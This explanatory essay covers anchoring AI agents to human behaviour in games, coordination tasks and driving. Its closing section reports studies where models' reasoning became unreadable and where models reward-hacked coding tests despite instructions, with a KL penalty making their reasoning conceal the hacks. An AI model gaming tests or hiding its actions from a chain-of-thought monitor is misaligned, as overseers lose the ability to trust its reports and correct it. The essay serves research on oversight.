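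AlphaStar also had an anchor to human play that was separate from the league. Every agent started from a policy trained to predict the actions in 971,000 human games, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from that policy. The main agents sometimes earned extra reward for constructing buildings in the same order as a human player had. In the smaller experiments, agents with no human data reached a rating of 149. Starting from the human-trained policy gave 1,020, the KL penalty raised that to 1,400, and the extra rewards raised it to 1,540. The KL penalty improved playing strength much more than adding past opponents to self-play did.

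The human data mainly helped the agents explore, since random play would almost never produce a winning sequence of thousands of actions. It did not make the finished program play like a person. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, and a professional, Diego Schwimer, described its strategies and style as entirely its own. An unfamiliar style can be an advantage in a competitive game.

### Cooking with people

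Unfamiliar behaviour does more harm when the agent and the person are on the same side. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 but gets 1 because the person doesn't make the move it expected.

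They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for a shared reward. They compared three kinds of agent in five kitchens. The first trained by self-play. The second came from a population of agents that trained in pairs, with copies of the best replacing the worst. The third finished its training with a frozen model of human players, made by behavioural cloning from half of the roughly 16 human games recorded in each kitchen.

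Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall advantage over both was statistically significant. Training agents in a population didn't fix the problems of self-play. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents of both kinds usually went only one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

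The differences were larger when a second clone took the place of people. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, which a clone can't do. A test with clones alone would have exaggerated the harm from self-play.

They also considered another explanation for their result. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with one may help by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the clone resembles people. They thought this unlikely because the population-trained agents had met a variety of partners and still failed. But agents that train together and copy one another can end up playing much the same way, so this was a weak test of whether variety helps.

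### Partners that are still learning to cook

Fictitious co-play tests variety more directly. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents independently by self-play. They froze three checkpoints of each: the untrained network, the agent when it earned about half its final reward, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent with all 96 checkpoints as partners.

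Partners from separate runs follow different conventions. Some go clockwise round the ring and others anticlockwise, so the new agent has to watch its partner and adapt. Its network has a memory, so it can adapt during a game. The checkpoints provide partners with different levels of skill without extra training. The table gives the average number of soups that a pair delivered. "Varied networks" means that the training partners also differed in the size and design of their networks.

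| Test partner | All checkpoints | Finished partners only | All checkpoints, varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the weaker checkpoints, deliveries with the human clone fell by more than half. Varied networks recovered some of that loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were present. The number of partners mattered less. Deliveries with the clone rose from 8.4 with 4 training partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. Extra partners don't always help, since the sales agent that trained with three fixed customer models did worse than those that trained with one.

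In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human clone. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner, although its lead over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). Teams with the clone-trained agent delivered about as much soup as teams with an agent from a population that trained together, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent.

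The players' movements help explain why weak partners mattered. People often stood still, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do, so an agent trained only with fully trained partners had little practice working around someone in the way. The fictitious co-play agent also split its work between two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

These results make Carroll and colleagues' alternative explanation more plausible, but they don't show that human data is unnecessary. The comparison was between 96 partners and a single clone that learned from half the data in 25 games. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and they cite an earlier experiment in which training with several human clones made agents more robust with new artificial partners.

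### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

Other-play tries to find behaviour that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1.0, but each member has only a one-in-nine chance of matching an agent from another run that chose one of the nine at random. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

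To find such choices, the designer lists the symmetries of the game, the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In every training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling. Agents can no longer rely on "the third lever", because one agent's third lever may be the other's seventh.

In the two-picture game, treating the words "red" and "blue" as interchangeable would swap their meanings between speaker and listener half the time, so every code would score 0.5, the same as guessing. If the speaker could also point, and pointing worked 90% of the time, other-play would lead to pointing. It would never lead to English, because nothing in the game distinguishes the English code from the swapped one.

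The main test of other-play was Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with agents from separate runs or with people, although Hu and colleagues describe the results with people as preliminary.

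Other-play needs someone to supply the right symmetries. Even then, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, several incompatible strategies can be equally good under other-play's objective, so separate runs may choose different ones. They prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but conclude that this problem doesn't capture the real aim, because researchers were trying to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

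### Newer tests with unfamiliar partners

Recent work mostly looks for better sources of variety. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes several methods that use generative models to create partners. It also describes one that mixes the learner's policy with random actions, so it needs no population trained in advance. The paper's own method predicts what a partner intends in versions of *Overcooked* and other games where each player sees only part of the scene, and its tests include people.

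Carroll and colleagues suggested that agents trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners. This approach beat existing methods when paired with unfamiliar agents, human clones and people, although the test with people used only two of the five original kitchens.

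High scores with artificial partners still overstate performance with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents that had trained with a range of imperfect partners. Scores with people were generally lower than scores with other agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience of the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains an agent to identify its partner's type and adjust during the game. The agent also did well with people, but the paper limits its claim to new partners whose strategies are similar to those in training.

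Hanabi is a harder test because, as *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) notes, good strategies often rely on arbitrary signals. That paper used reduced versions with three or four colours instead of five. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) lists six ways of training a population for such games, which differ partly in whether partners are rewarded for playing with copies of themselves, with the main agent, or both. This choice affects the population's variety because partners rewarded for playing with the main agent have a reason to adopt its conventions.

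### Language models that train against themselves

A language model can also use its previous version as an opponent. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, the previous version answers the prompts in a dataset, and the new version learns to favour the dataset's answers over those. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the dataset's answer as preferred and the previous version's as rejected. The previous version is also the reference model, and the new version replaces it after each round. Once the model's answers match the dataset's distribution, there is nothing left to correct. If people wrote the dataset, the human convention comes entirely from it, because the opponent keeps changing.

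Older versions can also serve as partners, as they sometimes did for Wang and colleagues' co-trained sales agents.

In another kind of self-play, one model writes problems and then solves them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. As proposer, the model wrote short Python programs and earned more reward when the solver failed on them. As solver, it predicted what each program would print. A filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

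The researchers varied how they scored each role. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. They scored the proposer on the solver's failures, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The starting model's accuracy was about 0.14.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
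|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 |
| Claimed output | Real output | not tested | 0.006 |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement earns full reward whatever the answer, as it does when a speaker and listener settle on the swapped code. The solvers rewarded for correct answers failed because the pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so the reward gave the solvers little to learn from. In a simpler programming language whose programs always give one definite output, those solvers stayed at about their starting accuracy.

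All of these runs included a KL term with a coefficient of 0.01, but it did not prevent the collapse. The filter worked because it checked the model against something external, the behaviour of the Python interpreter.

Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5% of faulty programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.004. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy fell to 0.42 at step 450, compared with 0.67 under the strict filter. Oddly, the late leak did more damage than the same leak from the start, so chance differences between runs may be large. The tests scored only answers and code, so they don't show whether the model's reasoning stayed readable.

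### Whether any partner resembles people

A varied population covers human conventions only if some members use them, or something close enough for the policy to adapt. This is easy in the ring-shaped kitchen, which has two directions. If each of 32 separately trained partners is equally likely to choose either direction, the chance that all choose the same one is about one in two billion. But with ten pictures and ten words, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and the chance that any of the 32 partners uses English is about one in 113,000. A policy trained with them might learn to work out a new partner's code from feedback over many rounds, but a person would find the first rounds useless.

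*Overcooked* is therefore a favourable case for training without human data. It has few conventions, and untrained agents happen to get in their partners' way, as people do. A larger population of such agents would not replace human data in training for negotiation in English.

The direct solution is to add partners that resemble people. Carroll and colleagues proposed putting several human models into the population, and argued that each could be inaccurate as long as together they covered the range of human behaviour. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does something similar for poker, training its agent against a league, its own frozen past versions and a set of hand-written weak players based on common human types.

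Past checkpoints can also supply human-like partners if training starts from a policy that imitates people, as AlphaStar's did. But the way a league chooses opponents can make these checkpoints rare in training. Under AlphaStar's weighting with p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats 99% of the time gets 1/2,500 the weight of one it beats half the time. This saves computing power in a competitive game, where the early versions would lose anyway. In a cooperative game, a similar rule that dropped weak partners would remove the ones fictitious co-play depends on.

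Agents may be able to learn some human conventions without a human-like partner. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used networks that compare the features of each possible action with the features of what the agent sees. The resulting agents, trained without human data, coordinated with people and behaved in ways people could interpret. This method suits signals that resemble what they mean, such as holding up three fingers to ask for three objects, but it would not help with the word "three", which doesn't resemble its meaning.

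## Does self-play tied to human data work with people?

Designers who have records of human play can build its conventions into self-play directly, by penalising each simulated player for straying from a model of how people play. AlphaStar's developers used such a penalty mainly to help their agents explore. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used one to get an agent that plays well and still resembles a person. Their method, piKL, works as follows:

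1. Train a network by behavioural cloning to predict people's moves.
2. Freeze the network and use it as the anchor, τ.
3. On each turn, search for the policy π that maximises the expected value of the player's move minus λ · KL(π‖τ).

If each move a had a fixed value Q(a), the best policy under the KL penalty would make π(a) proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the moves are worth 0 and 1 respectively. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1e, or about 0.27, so the better move gets about 23% of the probability. At λ = 0.1, it gets more than 99.9%.

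In a game where everyone moves at once, a move's value also depends on what the other players do. The version of piKL for such games therefore works in rounds. In each round, the program draws a move for every player from that player's current policy and calculates how well each alternative would have done against the moves it drew for the others. It then updates each policy to

π_t(a) ∝ exp{ [Q_{t−1}(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κ_{t−1} + λ) },

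where Q_{t−1}(a) is the move's average value over the rounds so far and κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero. A high κ keeps the early policies spread out while the averages are still unreliable. As κ shrinks, the rule approaches τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

If λ is too small, the players can settle on a convention that people rarely use. Suppose two allies each score 1 if they attack the same one of two provinces and 0 if they don't, and people in this position attack the northern one 90% of the time. If both allies use λ = 0.1, there are two stable outcomes: both attack the north more than 99.9% of the time, or both attack the south that often. The southern outcome is stable because the point for matching outweighs the penalty for departing from human play. Above about λ = 0.18, only the northern outcome remains.

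### Strength and resemblance to people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players write their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so players need to guess what their neighbours intend. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to signal through their moves. A player's score depends on its share of the centres, and the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

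Jacob and colleagues first tested piKL against six copies of the human clone. At λ = 0.1, it scored 21% and predicted human orders as accurately as the clone did. With a lighter anchor, at λ = 0.001, it scored 53%, compared with about 46% for the same kind of search with no anchor, and its predictions of human orders were about six percentage points more accurate than the unanchored search's.

The same pattern appeared in the card game Hanabi. The table shows how often each version's top choice matched a human player's move, and the average score when both players used that version. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because the scores are much larger.

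| Version | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, no anchor | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Human clone, no search | 63.6% | 8.8 |

The clone scores so badly partly because it draws its moves at random from its predictions, which include human mistakes. When it always plays its most likely move, it scores 19.7. The anchored versions probably beat the unanchored search because both methods estimate a move's value by assuming that the partner will play like the clone. That assumption is roughly true when both players have an anchor, but badly wrong when both search without one.

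Search can even improve predictions of human moves. In chess, adding search to a network trained on strong amateurs' games raised the share of their moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, search raised the figure for professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. Strong players plan ahead, so a model that also plans ahead can resemble them more closely than one that only imitates.

### Modelling others with a high λ and playing with a low one

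Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL to build Diplodocus, their Diplomacy agent, by replacing the single λ with a range of values. In each round of the search, the program draws a λ for each player, as if that player might be one of several types. On most turns, it draws from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001.

If one move is worth one percentage point of score more than another, a player of type λ = 0.1 multiplies the better move's odds by only 1.1, so it mostly follows human habit. A player of type λ = 0.0001 multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰, so it almost always picks the most valuable candidate move.

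Bakhtin and colleagues model others this way because a pure clone blunders too often. People seldom make obviously terrible moves, but a clone gives each of them some probability, and an agent trained against it learns to rely on those blunders. Types with a finite λ avoid the worst moves and still play in a broadly human way. Using several types also covers players of different skill.

Diplodocus needs to respond well to people's mistakes but doesn't need to copy them, which calls for a low λ. The other players don't know it plays this way, so the search doesn't assume they have adjusted to it. In the example with the two provinces, when an agent with λ = 0.1 has an ally with λ = 1, the only stable outcome is attacking the north, because the ally attacks there most of the time whatever the agent does. The agent follows the human convention despite its own low λ because it models the ally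 with a high λ.

On the opening turn, Diplodocus instead plays with λ = 0.01 and assigns higher λ values to the other players too, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

During training, the program plays against itself and runs this search on every turn. The results train one network to estimate how good a position is and another to propose plausible moves. The human clone stays fixed throughout. Because the simulated players play roughly like humans, the first network learns how good a position is when competent, human-like players continue the game.

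### A tournament with four agents

The best test of these ideas with people is a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested a larger group of programs against a mixed set of eight programs.

| Agent | Tie to human play | Average score with people | Average score with programs |
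|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Frozen clone as anchor, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 in training | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Frozen clone as anchor, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 in training | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Frozen clone as partner (best response) | 23% | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starts from human play, with the network that proposes moves frozen during self-play | not tested | 20% |
| DNVI | Starts from human play, then trains freely | not tested | 15% |
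| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Tying the agent to human play clearly helped. Diplodocus-High outscored DORA by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd, based on ratings that adjust for opponents and starting positions.

The games with humans provide much weaker evidence about which kind of tie is better. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by four points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly six. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these games alone don't clearly show which of the two is better, or that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

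The games with programs do show a difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, since each score there has a standard error of only one point. But five of the eight programs in the mixed set used piKL with a range of λ. Diplodocus was therefore playing mostly against the kind of player its search assumes, which probably exaggerates its lead over BRBot.

Three expert players also reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed sharply about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak.

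Their comments on BRBot were more consistent. It often gave support orders that made no sense, and one expert noticed that it signalled friendship to every other player at once. Another saw it support moves that suggested it was willing to lose its own centres. A policy that had learned which orders influence the clone might well look like this to a person, although the reviews can't confirm that explanation. DORA's reviewers mostly complained that it started conflicts with too many neighbours.

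### Starting from human play is not enough

DORA's poor result was not due to a lack of skill. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which introduced DORA, reports that a version trained for a two-player, zero-sum form of the game beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an older program based on human data. One copy of SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Each program did badly among players that followed the other's conventions.

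DORA agents also did poorly among agents from a separate training run. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. This fits the two-province example, since without an anchor each run can settle on its own way of matching orders.

Training the networks on human games before self-play is a simpler remedy. It gave DNVI a better starting point but didn't keep it close to human play. In the mixed set, DNVI scored only two points more than DORA, which had no such start. Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how well the agents predicted human moves. Both DORA and DNVI moved away from human play during training, while Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy high as its score rose.

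DNVI-NPU is only partly anchored to human play. Its move-proposal network is trained on human data and then frozen during self-play, so the search considers only moves that people might make, but nothing ties its choice among those moves to human habits. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, an agent of this type easily beat SearchBot, scoring 36% against six copies of it, but the best results required stopping training early. Jacob and colleagues found that DNVI-NPU predicted 37.8% of human orders, more than DORA's 29.1% but far less than their anchored search did.

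### Hanabi with human partners

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested anchored play in a game where the agent and the person share a score. They began with a clone trained on about 240,000 two-player games from a public website and used the anchor in three places:

1. Anchored search with four levels of λ generated games by players of different skill, and a second network learned to imitate them.
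2. A new agent learned a best response to that network, with a small penalty for moves that the human clone thought unlikely.
3. During play, a further search corrected serious mistakes but otherwise stayed close to the trained agent.

The penalty in the second step adds λ ln τ(a) to each move's value, with λ = 0.1. A move that people make one time in a thousand must therefore be worth about 0.7 points more than one they nearly always make to score equally well. This settles close calls in favour of the move people usually make, but does not rule out a much better one.

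The comparison agent learned a best response to the original clone, with no penalty. Fifty-six people of mixed skill each played with both agents and with a human expert. In a second trial, experts played repeatedly with the two agents, for about 110 games with each.

| Partner | Average score, mixed players | Average score, experts | Perfect games, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | not tested | not tested |
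| Best response to the clone | 16.7 | 21.2 | 22.5% |
| Anchored agent | 17.2 | 22.2 | 31.9% |

Human experts did worse with the mixed group than either agent did, because strangers with different conventions often misread one another. The two agents' scores with this group are too close to show which agent is better. With experts as partners, the anchored agent's lead is larger but still not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for perfect games).

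The best response averaged 23.2 with the clone it had trained against and 16.7 with people. The drop isn't a fair measure of exploitation, because some of those people were beginners and a team that makes three mistakes scores nothing. But 23.2 is suspiciously high with a partner as weak as the clone, and Hu and colleagues take it as a sign of overfitting.

In both Diplomacy and Hanabi, the anchored agent finished ahead of the best response to a clone, but not by a decisive margin in any human trial. I would be surprised if the advantage were zero in both games, but it is clearly much smaller than the advantage of using human data at all.

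*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports Hanabi trials with people in which a team's final score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the AI. In newer trials, researchers therefore also ask players about the partnership. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played with another person, with a rule-based program derived from human play, and with an agent that had learned Hanabi by playing with that program. The study used these games to develop questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems.

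### When human data is scarce

Few tasks come with 240,000 recorded games. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) gave each method at most 1,858 two-player Hanabi games to learn from. They tested the methods with stand-ins for people, which they had built by applying anchored self-play to more than 100,000 games.

| Method | Human games used | Average score with stand-ins |
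|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Anchored self-play | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Unanchored self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Anchored self-play did only slightly better than self-play with no human data, and much worse than a best response to a frozen clone. Off-belief learning did best. It uses no human games and trains a series of policies, each of which reasons in more depth than the last. Fictitious co-play and other-play, which also use no human data, scored about 14.

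The clone is probably the weak point. It scored 2.1 on its own, so the penalty pulled the policy towards very poor play. The best response scored 22.6 when Dizdarević and colleagues trained it against a clone of the full dataset, which suggests that more data would have helped the anchored agent too. The ranking is not settled, because with three players anchored self-play scored 14.0 and the best response 11.9. The two methods also used different types of network, so the anchor may not explain the whole gap.

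Dizdarević and colleagues also varied the penalty's strength when they built the stand-ins. When they started from the clone and trained with no penalty, the resulting policies were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. This agrees with the Diplomacy results for DNVI.

### Thirty minutes of driving

Much less data was enough in simulated driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to drive every car, bicycle and pedestrian in scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and it didn't favour human driving styles. The anchor was a policy trained to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by the people at the wheel of Waymo's cars. The network then trained by self-play for the equivalent of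 about 63 years.

In the main test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes. The other road users followed recorded human trajectories.

| Human driving used | Trips without a failure | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
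| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often, so the share of trips without a failure hardly changed. With 10 minutes, at-fault collisions also fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

Part of that rise may come from the test itself. A recorded driver can't brake in response to the policy, so it will run into the back of any car that is slower than the one in the recording. The anchored policies took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a trip, while the unanchored policy took 3.8. Collisions that weren't the policy's fault occurred in 0.6% of trips without an anchor, 2.5% with the 10-minute anchor, and 0.6% with 30 hours of data. In a separate set of 200 difficult scenes, the 10-minute anchor lowered total collisions from 8.7% to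 6.9%.

The remaining collisions were also less severe. Without an anchor, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% with an anchor. Serious injuries become much more likely above that threshold.

On its own, the 30-minute clone completed only 37% of trips without a failure, compared with 97% for the policy it anchored. A poor clone can still be useful because the reward already trains the policy to arrive safely. The clone mainly has to show which of the many safe ways of driving people prefer, such as how fast to go and how much room to leave.

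This may also be why driving needed less data than Hanabi. Thirty minutes of driving contains about 18,000 recorded decisions, while the 1,858 Hanabi games contain about 120,000 moves. A driver's pace and following distance are visible in almost every second of a recording, but the meaning of a Hanabi hint depends on the cards and on earlier hints, so a small dataset may contain very few examples of any one convention.

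The training also used human data beyond the 30 minutes. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. A policy with the 30-minute anchor that trained in only ten of these scenes caused a collision in about 14% of trips.

### The other direction of the penalty

Cornelisse and colleagues put the anchor first in the KL divergence, KL(τ‖π), as Dizdarević and colleagues did, whereas Diplodocus puts the policy first. In the example with human probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, at λ = 0.1, putting the policy first gives the more valuable move more than 99.9% of the probability, while putting the anchor first gives it 91% and leaves 9% for the usual human move.

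Putting the anchor first therefore preserves human habits more firmly, including bad ones. That could be one reason the anchored cars left the road more often, although Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test the other direction. Jacob and colleagues, whose methods for chess and Diplomacy imply opposite directions, thought that having some reasonable penalty mattered more than its exact form.

### Recorded people

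Recorded drivers are the most limited kind of frozen partner, because they don't respond to the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues also used simulated drivers that follow simple rules and slow down for the car ahead. In the 200 difficult scenes, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with recorded drivers and from 3.8% to 2.8% with simulated drivers. The benefit was smaller when the other cars could react, and human drivers can react in more ways than the simulated ones.

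Another experiment trained policies directly against the recordings instead of using self-play. In tests with recorded drivers, these policies had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, the lowest of any method. When every car in the scene used the same policy, the rate rose to 0.8% to 1.2%. A developer who tested only against the recordings would have chosen a policy that had learned to drive around traffic that never reacts.

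## Does anchoring keep a model's reasoning readable and faithful?

People can judge a simulated driver or a Hanabi partner entirely by what it does. A reasoning model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and developers use that text for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring this text, because a monitor can look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

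An anchor might keep a model's reasoning readable or keep it faithful to what the model goes on to do. These aims can conflict. In the best available experiment, a KL penalty kept the reasoning looking like an honest attempt at the problem while the model cheated.

### When only the answer earns reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known case of reasoning that became hard to read. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a set format, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to follow and often mixed languages such as English and Chinese.

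DeepSeek first trained R1's base model on a few thousand readable solutions, so that reinforcement learning started from better prose. It also rewarded the model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. This reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek accepted that because it made the reasoning more readable.

A reward of this kind can't detect English words that have lost their usual meanings. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads reasoning from advanced models that most users never see. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* (roughly, "Humans are finding AI harder and harder to understand"), summarises a podcast interview in which Schoen described words that became far more common during training, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade". Schoen estimated that these words were close to their English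 meanings about a third of the time and too vague to interpret the rest. In one case, the model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then carried on with the mathematics.

Some of the words had a recognisable use. For example, "craft" tended to appear when the model moved from working on a problem to composing its answer for the user. Schoen's explanation is that shorthand could develop because nothing in training required the reasoning to be in standard English. These are one reader's impressions, so they show that the habit exists but not how common it is across models.

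*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on human readers. The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct.

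The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. People could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. A longer time limit might have reduced the errors, since some of the difficulty came from the length of the solutions.

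Readable reasoning may still be of little use to a monitor. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether an outside verifier can reach the same answer from that reasoning. For the first test, it cuts the reasoning off at successive points and measures how much the model's predicted answers change. If they barely change, the model did not need most of what it wrote. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure that reasoning passes either test.

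### Does a KL penalty keep the text readable?

Kirchner and colleagues applied a small KL penalty in all their runs, including the one whose solutions became unintelligible. DeepSeek-R1's penalty was also weak (β = 0.001). A KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. A stronger penalty might have kept the reasoning readable, but neither team compared the readability of otherwise identical runs at different values of β.

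A rough calculation shows why the strength of the penalty matters. Suppose "illusions" makes up one token in 100,000 under the reference and one in 1,000 under the policy. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the word would appear about ten times and the divergence would be about 36 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.036. If the word contributes nothing to the answer, the penalty puts some pressure on the policy to drop it. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and using the word raises the chance of one by four percentage points, the expected gain is 0.04, which exceeds the penalty and favors keeping the word.

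At β = 0.02, the penalty for the same habit is 0.72, and very few verbal habits could raise the reward enough to offset that. But a penalty that strong would also discourage useful new ways of reasoning.

### A KL penalty that hides reward hacking

The most direct test of faithfulness comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. There were three ways to cheat the tests that graded the programs. The instructions described these hacks and asked the models not to use them, but the reward depended on passing the tests, so hacking was almost the only way to earn it.

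The researchers trained with DAPO and added a KL penalty (β = 0.02) in some runs. A language model compared each response's reasoning with its code. It counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the code used a hack not considered in the reasoning or left out one planned there.

Olmo-3-32b learned to hack with or without the penalty. Its reasoning mostly described the hack when there was no penalty, but was less faithful with the penalty in all three pairs of runs, each with a different random seed. Golechha and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-32b with a single seed, and its reasoning was unfaithful about 70% of the time even without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it. They suggest that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had already taught it to write as if it were solving them honestly.

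The penalty therefore kept the trained model's reasoning close to how the original model wrote, as its designers would want. But the original model wrote about solving problems, which the trained model was no longer doing.

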